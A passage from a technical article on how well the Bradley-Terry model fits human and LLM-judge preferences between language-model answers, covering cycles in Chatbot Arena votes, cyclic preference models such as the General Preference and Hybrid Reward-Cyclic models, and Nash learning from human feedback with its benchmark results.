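| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The two sizes of Llama 3 show the effect. Based on their results against the same other models, the 70-billion-parameter version should beat the 8-billion-parameter one 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between the two.

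The likelihood-ratio statistic for the three multipliers was 177.6, compared with about 3 expected by chance. It was still 104 after division by 1.71 to allow for the extra variation in the votes. The 2025 multipliers were also jointly significant (p = 0.004), although the estimate for each relation was imprecise.

Changes over time don't seem to explain the result. Giving every model a separate score for each week left the multipliers almost unchanged. Bakshi and colleagues also checked unrelated models that joined the site within two weeks of each other, in case new models attract unusual votes. The multiplier for those pairs was 0.99.

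These findings count against limited attention as the main explanation for the misfit between related models, since missed differences would make the votes more even, not less. Dropping ties may leave mainly the voters who noticed a difference, because those who see none may choose a tie. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 35% between unrelated models. But all three multipliers were still above 1 when each tie was counted as half a win for each side, which pulls the shares towards 50%. Inattention could still affect other pairs.

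### A significant misfit can be small

Correcting for these relations hardly changed the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues found that scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8 on Arena's scale. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models changed order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models had little influence on the scores.

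The multipliers also improved average loss only slightly. A likelihood-ratio statistic of 177.6 over 1.14 million votes amounts to an improvement of about 0.00008 nats per vote. With so many votes, even an improvement this small is highly statistically significant.

The misfit matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. When Bakshi and colleagues tested ordinary scores on votes left out of the fit, the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9% too small. At the usual gap between such models, this changes the predicted win rate by only about one percentage point, but the error can be larger for a particular pair. For example, the scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, and it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

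In simulations, estimates of the win rate between two related models based on votes against other models stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes were used. About 260 direct votes between the two models measured the win rate to within about three points.

The same caution applies to close contests at the top of the leaderboard. In November 2026, the scores of the first- and third-placed models implied that the first would win about 52% of their contests. A typical error of two percentage points per pair, as in Xing's older sample, would be as large as the first model's margin above 50%. A model's score averages over many opponents, so its place is more reliable than any one predicted win rate. But direct votes between the first and third models are needed to support a claim that people prefer the first in a direct comparison.

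### Votes pooled over many prompts

Arena's main ranking gives each language model one score for all kinds of prompts, whereas a reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt. Pooling can create a misfit that doesn't exist on any single prompt. Suppose a third of the prompts are about code, a third about writing and a third about mathematics, and that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for each subject:

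| Prompts | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Writing | 1 | 4 | 2 | 20% |
| Mathematics | 2 | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| All together | – | – | – | 51% |

B also beats C, and C beats A, in 51% of all comparisons. The pooled votes therefore contain a majority cycle, even though separate scores for each subject would fit perfectly. A test on the pooled votes would correctly reject the assumption that each language model has a single score, but that would not be evidence against giving each answer a single score.

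Bakshi and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by sorting the prompts of the 2025 votes into 20 topics and giving every model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers rose to 1.46 for versions, 1.20 for sizes and 1.24 for other models from the same company. But the topics were broad, so prompts within a topic could still favour different models.

They also ran an experiment with language models as judges so they could repeat the same prompt. Eight language models answered 200 prompts, and four judges made 138,400 choices among two or three answers. The researchers tested Luce's choice axiom, that a third option doesn't change the odds between two others. They started with one model's answer and a rival answer from an unrelated model, then added a third answer from either a close relative of the first model or a third company's model of similar strength. If the relative's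 answer takes votes mainly from the first model's answer, the odds should shift towards the rival.

When the researchers pooled the choices over prompts, the log-odds shifted towards the rival by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The shift was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) when they compared choices within each prompt. Related models tended to do well on the same prompts, which may account for much of the pooled effect, but two of the four judges still showed a clear shift within prompts.

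In a dataset of human judgments of summaries, votes between two summaries from the same language model were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores implied (interval 1.08 to 1.24). The effect was not clear in the training part of the dataset alone, so Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether reward models have the same problem as Arena's scores.

### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Language models can judge the same three answers to every prompt far more cheaply than people can. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used the prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed opponent. For each of four groups of three models, they counted the prompts on which a judge's preferences formed a cycle.

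The researchers took each preference from the probabilities the judge gave to the two answers. They used the judge's least random setting, presented the answers in both orders, and averaged two runs for each order. Chance therefore affected these preferences less than it affects single human votes.

| Strength of the three models | Cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
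|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles on 25% of the prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and mostly followed its biases, such as favoring answers in a particular position. Both judges are now old, so current models may produce fewer cycles.

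The cycle rate again does not reflect all of the misfit. Xu and colleagues also measured how far each probability was from the value calculated from the other two pairs with the product rule. For GPT-4-Turbo, two of the groups both had a cycle rate of 4.0%, but the average deviation was 0.112 in the group where all the gaps were clear and 0.122 in the group where the top two models were close.

When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, the win rates among 20 language models contained no majority cycle, even though there were cycles on single prompts. A few majority cycles appeared when they used one run per comparison with the answers in random order. In the three-subject example, by contrast, pooling created a cycle.

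The averaged win rates still broke the product rule, and the ranking changed with the choice of the fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues found that comparing every model with every other and fitting the Bradley-Terry model gave more stable rankings and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Averaging over many opponents makes the ranking less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't change the judge's preferences on individual prompts. Reward-model training data labeled by such a judge would still contain cycles among the answers to some prompts, even if the judge's overall ranking of language models contained none.

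## Models and training methods that keep the cyclic component

To keep the cycles in people's preferences, a developer has to replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that can represent cycles, and use a training method that works directly with the model's predictions for pairs. Converting those predictions into one reward per answer would discard the cycles again. Researchers have built such models and training methods, and some have raised the benchmark scores of small language models, though it is doubtful that cycles had much to do with the improvement.

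### Models that read both answers together

The most direct approach is a network that takes a prompt and two answers as input and outputs the probability that people prefer the first answer. Because it doesn't score each answer separately, it can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The drawback, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out, is that the computation grows with the square of the number of answers. Comparing every pair among K answers takes K(K − 1)/2 runs of the network, so five answers need 10 runs and a hundred need 4,950. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel any position bias, doubles the number of runs. A reward model runs only once per answer.

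### One arrow per answer

The General Preference Model, published in 2025, can represent cycles at close to the cost of a reward model. Its network runs once per answer and produces an embedding, which is a short list of numbers, instead of a single score. The log-odds of answer i over answer j are then a product of the two embeddings:

$$\ell_{ij}=v_i^{\top}W\,v_j,\qquad W^{\top}=-W$$

The matrix W is antisymmetric, so swapping the answers only changes the sign of the score, and the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. Multiplying the embeddings takes almost no time compared with running the network.

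With two numbers per answer, each embedding is an arrow in a plane. If L is an arrow's length and φ its angle, the formula becomes

$$\ell_{ij}=L_iL_j\sin(\varphi_j-\varphi_i)$$

An answer therefore beats any answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. The model can represent rock-paper-scissors with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so that each answer beats the next one round the circle. If each arrow is about 0.89 long, the log-odds are 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.87, or about 0.69, and each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with the next. The Bradley-Terry fit reduces this pure cycle to three equal scores.

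The plane can also represent ordinary scores. If every arrow has the coordinates (s, 1), the product is the first answer's s minus the second's, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The plane can also represent mixtures of scores and cycles. The arrows (1, 0) for A, (2.46, 0.41) for B and (−2.46, 0.41) for C reproduce the votes of 60, 60 and 88 almost exactly.

Two dimensions are enough to match the log-odds between every pair in a set of three answers. Four answers have six log-odds, which may take four dimensions to match, and larger sets can require more. The developer therefore has to decide how complicated a pattern the model can learn by choosing the number of dimensions.

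### Adding a score to the cyclic term

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, criticizes the General Preference Model for mixing rank and cycles in the same embedding. Suppose three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. Two-dimensional vectors can't represent this, because the cycle's vectors must spread around the whole circle, while the fourth answer can only beat vectors less than half a turn from its own in one direction. Four dimensions are enough, because the model can put the cycle in one plane and the fourth answer's advantage in another.

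The paper's alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, gives each answer both a reward and an embedding:

$$\ell_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^{\top}W\,v_j$$

The embeddings all have length 1, which limits the size of the cyclic term, so an answer with a high enough reward can rank above every member of a cycle. The network also adjusts the weight of the cyclic term based on the prompt.

The paper also argues that a General Preference Model of any fixed size must fail on some cycles, but its proof doesn't establish this. The proof places the cycle's arrows at the same angles in every plane, then shows that no additional arrow can beat them all. However, longer arrows could represent the same preferences in one plane, leaving the other planes free for an arrow that beats the rest. A cycle that needs every dimension might still leave none for such a winner, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The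 hybrid model is itself a General Preference Model with two extra coordinates, one of them fixed. Its advantage is that it learns an overall winner more easily.

An experiment with constructed preferences supports that more modest claim. The researchers chose prompts with four answers, each rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Three of the answers formed a cycle when each pair was judged on a different quality, and the fourth was better than the others on all the chosen qualities. A single score per answer can get at most five of the six pairs right. The hybrid model learned to recognize the best answer sooner than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and reached a higher final accuracy. The two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle.

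The second term is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average to zero. Otherwise it also affects rank, because it helps some answers against the average opponent, as a higher score would. In a trained model with two-dimensional embeddings, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). Its length was 0.53, where 1 would mean that all the embeddings pointed the same way. A developer therefore can't treat the learned rewards as the scores from a least-squares split of the log-odds.

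### Shrinking cycles that the votes do not support

A model that can represent any cycle can also fit apparent cycles that are due to chance. Okahara and colleagues address this with a Bayesian model for a fixed set of items that people or animals have compared repeatedly. Each pair's log-odds are the sum of a score difference, a cyclic value and, if the researcher has relevant data, a term for known features of the pair.

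The model starts with a horseshoe prior, under which most of the cyclic component is close to zero. One shared parameter pulls all the cyclic values towards zero, while separate parameters allow individual cyclic patterns to remain large if the votes strongly support them. The program then draws thousands of sets of log-odds that are plausible given the votes and the prior. The proportion of draws without a majority cycle is the probability that the majorities are transitive.

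The model sorts the items into an ordered series of blocks instead of forcing them into a complete ranking. Every item beats every item in the lower blocks with a probability above some threshold, and items within a block are unordered. For the votes on A, B and C, if we simplify by replacing the horseshoe prior with the assumption that every vote share was equally likely beforehand, the probability that a majority of the population prefers A to B is about 98%. The probability for A over C is the same, and B over C is almost certain. With a threshold of 95%, the result is the full order A, B, C. With a threshold of 99%, all three fall into one block, because neither B nor C can be separated from A. A second summary, a graph of the individual majorities that pass the threshold, would still show that B beats C.

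Okahara and colleagues tested their intransitive model on simulated contests among ten items, with 20 comparisons per pair. A Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model gave 95% intervals for the log-odds of each pair, but only 36% of them contained the true value. The intransitive model's intervals were about twice as wide and contained it 93% of the time. For the part of the log-odds that score differences can express, coverage was 92% for the Bradley-Terry model and 95% for the intransitive model, so the Bradley-Terry model's errors were mainly on individual pairs. The data were simulated from an extended version of the intransitive model, and the cyclic component made up more than half of the squared log-odds on average, compared with 4.2% in Xing's Arena sample.

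The researchers also analysed 10,693 fights among ten canaries from 1936 and 1937. Males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates in the breeding season. The cyclic component accounted for 43% of the squared log-odds, and every draw contained a majority cycle. At the strictest error limit, all ten birds fell into one block. For nine guanacos with 503 encounters, the probability that the majorities were transitive was 63%. The only male came last whenever the model separated the animals, but there was little evidence for the order among the females.

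This approach is better suited to a short leaderboard than to a reward model. The number of cyclic dimensions grows with the square of the number of items, and the main calculation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so doubling the items takes about 64 times as much computation. The results for pairs that nobody has compared are extrapolations. The model also has no network that could evaluate a new answer from its text.

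### From rewards to a language model's answers

A preference model affects users only through the answers that a language model learns to write. In the standard method, the developer looks for the policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the language model writes each answer, that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

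A larger β makes the penalty less important. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. That can hold for every pair of answers only if r(y) minus log(π(y)/π_base(y))/β is the same for all of them. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{z}\pi_{\text{base}}(z)\,e^{\beta r(z)}}$$

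Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the rewards can become large in the policy, because the reward is in the exponent. If one answer's reward is too high by δ, its odds against any other answer are too high by a factor of e^(βδ). The table applies the formula to the fitted scores of A, B and C for a base model that writes each answer a third of the time.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
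| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 10 | 24% | 76% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 99.7% | under 0.1% |

Although B leads A by only 0.12 and 60% of people prefer A to B, a strongly optimized language model almost always writes B. Optimization also magnifies the effect of comparing some pairs more often than others. With 300 comparisons of A and B instead of 100, A leads by 0.19, so at β = 10 the trained model would write A about 6.7 times as often as B.

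### Training for pairwise wins

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, doesn't use rewards. It pits two policies against each other. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first policy's answer. The developer looks for the policy with the best result against its most dangerous rival:

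$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Any policy wins half the time against an exact copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50% against every opponent. The solution, called a Nash equilibrium, guarantees at least 50%.

For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, voting theorists call the solution a maximal lottery. Kreweras introduced the idea, and Fishburn developed it as a rule for elections in which chance decides between candidates when no candidate beats all the others. Halpern and colleagues note that a linear program can find it.

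In the pure cycle, the Nash solution is to write each answer a third of the time. If a language model wrote A more often than B or C, a rival that always wrote C would beat it more than half the time. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so training on them would keep the base model's proportions, while the Nash solution is the same for any base model.

For the votes of 60, 60 and 88, the Nash solution puts all the probability on A, because A beats both B and C by a majority. Liu and colleagues prove that if no pair is exactly tied, one answer gets all the probability if and only if it is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other answer by a majority. In their example, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all three. The solution puts all the probability on the fourth, so the cycle has no effect on the output.

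When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the mixture can give the highest probability to the answer with the lowest average share of wins. Suppose that A beats B in 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 55%. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are 60 points for A over B, 40 for B over C and 10 for C over A, so the language model would write A 36% of the time, B 9% and C 55%. C has the lowest average share of wins, at 42.5%. It gets the highest probability because it is the only answer that beats A, and the only answer that beats C is B, which loses heavily to A.

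The mixture is also sensitive to small errors when a majority is narrow. If C beat A in only 51% of comparisons, A's probability would be 39%. If the figure were 49%, A would be a Condorcet winner and its probability would jump to 100%, while the Bradley-Terry scores would hardly change. A few hundred votes aren't enough to reliably distinguish 49% from 51%.

A penalty for moving away from the base model softens such jumps. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a base model that writes A, B and C equally often, the solution for the votes of 60, 60 and 88 is about 62% A, 30% B and 7% C. Halpern and colleagues report that the penalized game always has a unique equilibrium. They also note that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't affect a maximal lottery. A near-copy can change the lottery, however slight the difference. In the Bradley-Terry fit to these votes, adding even an exact copy of A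 or B moves A into first place.

Developers can't list every possible answer, so they approach the equilibrium through self-play. In each round, the current language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the current model's other answers. Training then raises the probability of the answers that win most:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

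Here η is the step size. If a language model starts by writing A, B and C equally often, the answers win 57%, 59% and 34% of comparisons with its own output, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win. At first, B's probability rises fastest, as it would under Borda's rule. But as C becomes rarer, B gets fewer easy wins against it, and once C's share falls below 26%, A's probability rises faster than B's. With a step size of 1, A overtakes B in the fourth round. This update rule differs from reward training because the opponents change along with the policy.

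In a pure cycle, the policy can keep moving from one answer to the next, so the convergence guarantee applies to the average policy over many rounds. Self-play keeps cycles only if the preference model can represent them. The Bradley-Terry model can't, because some answer always has the highest score and beats all the others. For A, B and C, the equilibrium would be B.

### Benchmark results

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares the Bradley-Terry model, the General Preference Model and the hybrid model on RewardBench 2, where a preference model has to find a good answer among several candidates. All three were trained on the same dataset of about 80,000 preferences. The table gives their average accuracy over the benchmark's six subjects.

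| Preference model | Based on Gemma-2B-it | Based on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference, 2 dimensions | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference, 4 dimensions | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 dimensions and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 dimensions and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best hybrid model beat the best alternative by 1.23 points on the smaller network and 0.85 points on the larger one. Minor design choices changed scores by about as much. Removing the part that adjusts the cyclic term to the prompt lowered the score of the smaller network's best model by 1.14 points. With the larger network and four dimensions, removing the limit on embedding length raised the score by 0.58 points, to 71.25%, the highest figure in the paper.

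The paper emphasizes the hybrid's results on Ties, a category where several answers are equally valid and the model should rank them all above the wrong ones. On the smaller network, the hybrid got 39.22% right (40 of 102), compared with 37.25% (38) for the Bradley-Terry model. On the larger one, it got 74.51% (76), compared with 73.53% (75). A model that gives each answer a single score can also rank valid answers above wrong ones, so success on Ties doesn't show that a model has learned cycles.

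The researchers then used each preference model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three rounds of self-play, with five answers per prompt in each round. They tested the trained models on two benchmarks that use language models as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the judge prefers the trained model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts and compares the answers with those of an early GPT-4. In the table, "scheduled" means that self-play changes the weights of the hybrid model's two terms from round to round.

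| Preference model | AlpacaEval, Gemma-based | Arena-Hard, Gemma-based | AlpacaEval, Llama-based | Arena-Hard, Llama-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.13% | 29.9% | 33.13% | 29.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.08% | 40.9% | 40.56% | 43.7% |
| General Preference | 40.25% | 42.1% | 41.14% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 43.00% | 43.6% | 40.62% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, scheduled | 44.75% | 46.8% | 41.90% | 44.7% |

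Any of the preference models produced most of the improvement over the untrained model. With the Gemma-based versions, the hybrid and its schedule added 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard compared with the Bradley-Terry model. With the Llama-based versions, they added only 1.3 and 1.0. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the scheduled hybrid based on Llama scored 7.86 out of 10, below the untrained model's 8.07.

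The schedule suggests that cycles were not the main cause. The best results came from weighting the score difference by 2, 1.71 and 1.58 in the three rounds and the cyclic term by 0, 0.29 and 0.42, so the first round ignored the cyclic term. When the researchers reversed the schedule to emphasize the cyclic term early, the Llama-based score on AlpacaEval fell from 41.90% to 38.66%. Another variant gave the cyclic term a negative weight in every round, so training worked against whatever cycles the model had learned. It still scored 40.15%, less than half a point below the ordinary hybrid and the Bradley-Terry model.

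Some of the gain may come from how the extra term affects the learned rewards. Chance may also account for part of it, because the paper gives a single result for each setting and does not report how much results vary between training runs. A test of the cyclic term would need prompts on which human majorities are known to form cycles, with new votes to check the predictions.

### Predicting new votes

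The Arena votes allow a more direct test, because researchers can hide some of them and check whether a more flexible model predicts them better. Bakshi and colleagues hid either a random fifth of the votes, all votes on a fifth of the language-model pairs, or the most recent votes. Each method then predicted whether each hidden vote was a win, a loss or a tie. The Bradley-Terry model with ties had an average prediction loss of about 1,050 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per vote.

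One of the alternatives was a General Preference Model with four extra numbers for each language model, or more than 500 in total for the 2023–24 data. None of the flexible models that learned from votes alone improved the overall loss by more than 0.2 millinats, and they did worse than the Bradley-Terry model on pairs they had not seen. In Xing's smaller sample of Arena votes, the total misfit was only about 0.9 millinats per decisive vote, so even a perfect model of the cycles would have improved the loss very little.

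A six-parameter correction based on which language models were related did better, improving the loss by 0.96 millinats on random votes from 2023–24 and by 1.13 on unseen pairs. But 0.91 of the 0.96 came from predicting ties more accurately, since related models tie more often. When Bakshi and colleagues used only the part of the correction that makes votes between related models more decisive, predictions of which model would win those votes improved by just 0.29 millinats. A flexible model that beats the Bradley-Terry model at predicting wins, losses and ties may therefore have learned more about ties than about preferences between the answers.

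These results are strong evidence against using embeddings to rank language models on a leaderboard. They are weaker evidence about reward models, which evaluate single answers and can use the text to recognize a pattern across many prompts. But reward models are at greater risk of fitting noise, because their data usually has only one vote per pair. Cycles among three answers therefore often arise by chance, and a network with enough capacity can learn them as if they were real.

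### When the majority winner is the wrong choice

Nash learning has a theoretical advantage even when people's preferences contain no cycles. Suppose each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with differences in value multiplied by a factor η. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues that, for large η, Nash learning's distortion is at most about η/2. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee less. A policy that always writes the answer with the highest Bradley-Terry reward has a distortion of at least about η. If η is 20, so that a difference of 0.1 in value produces an 88% majority, these bounds are roughly 10 and 20. Both are very loose guarantees, and they don't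 show which method does better with typical preferences.

Liu and colleagues also argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, because it mixes several answers whenever there is no Condorcet winner. But the mixing depends on cycles, not on how many people disagree. If there are two answers and 51% of people prefer one, a model trained by Nash learning without a penalty always produces that answer, just as it would if everyone preferred it. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers similar rewards when the split is 51% to 49%, so a language model trained with a moderate β would still produce both.

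A majority also doesn't show how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, most people prefer the answer that leaves the grants out, although including them has the higher average value. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to those two answers also scores the one without the grants higher, so keeping the cyclic component doesn't correct this mistake.

With three answers, the Bradley-Terry fit and Nash learning can favor different ones. When 60 people rank the answers X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X, the Bradley-Terry fit puts Y first, which everyone ranks first or second. Nash learning would always write X, which 40 of the 100 people like least. Which result is better again depends on whether those 40 people misjudged X or have different tastes.
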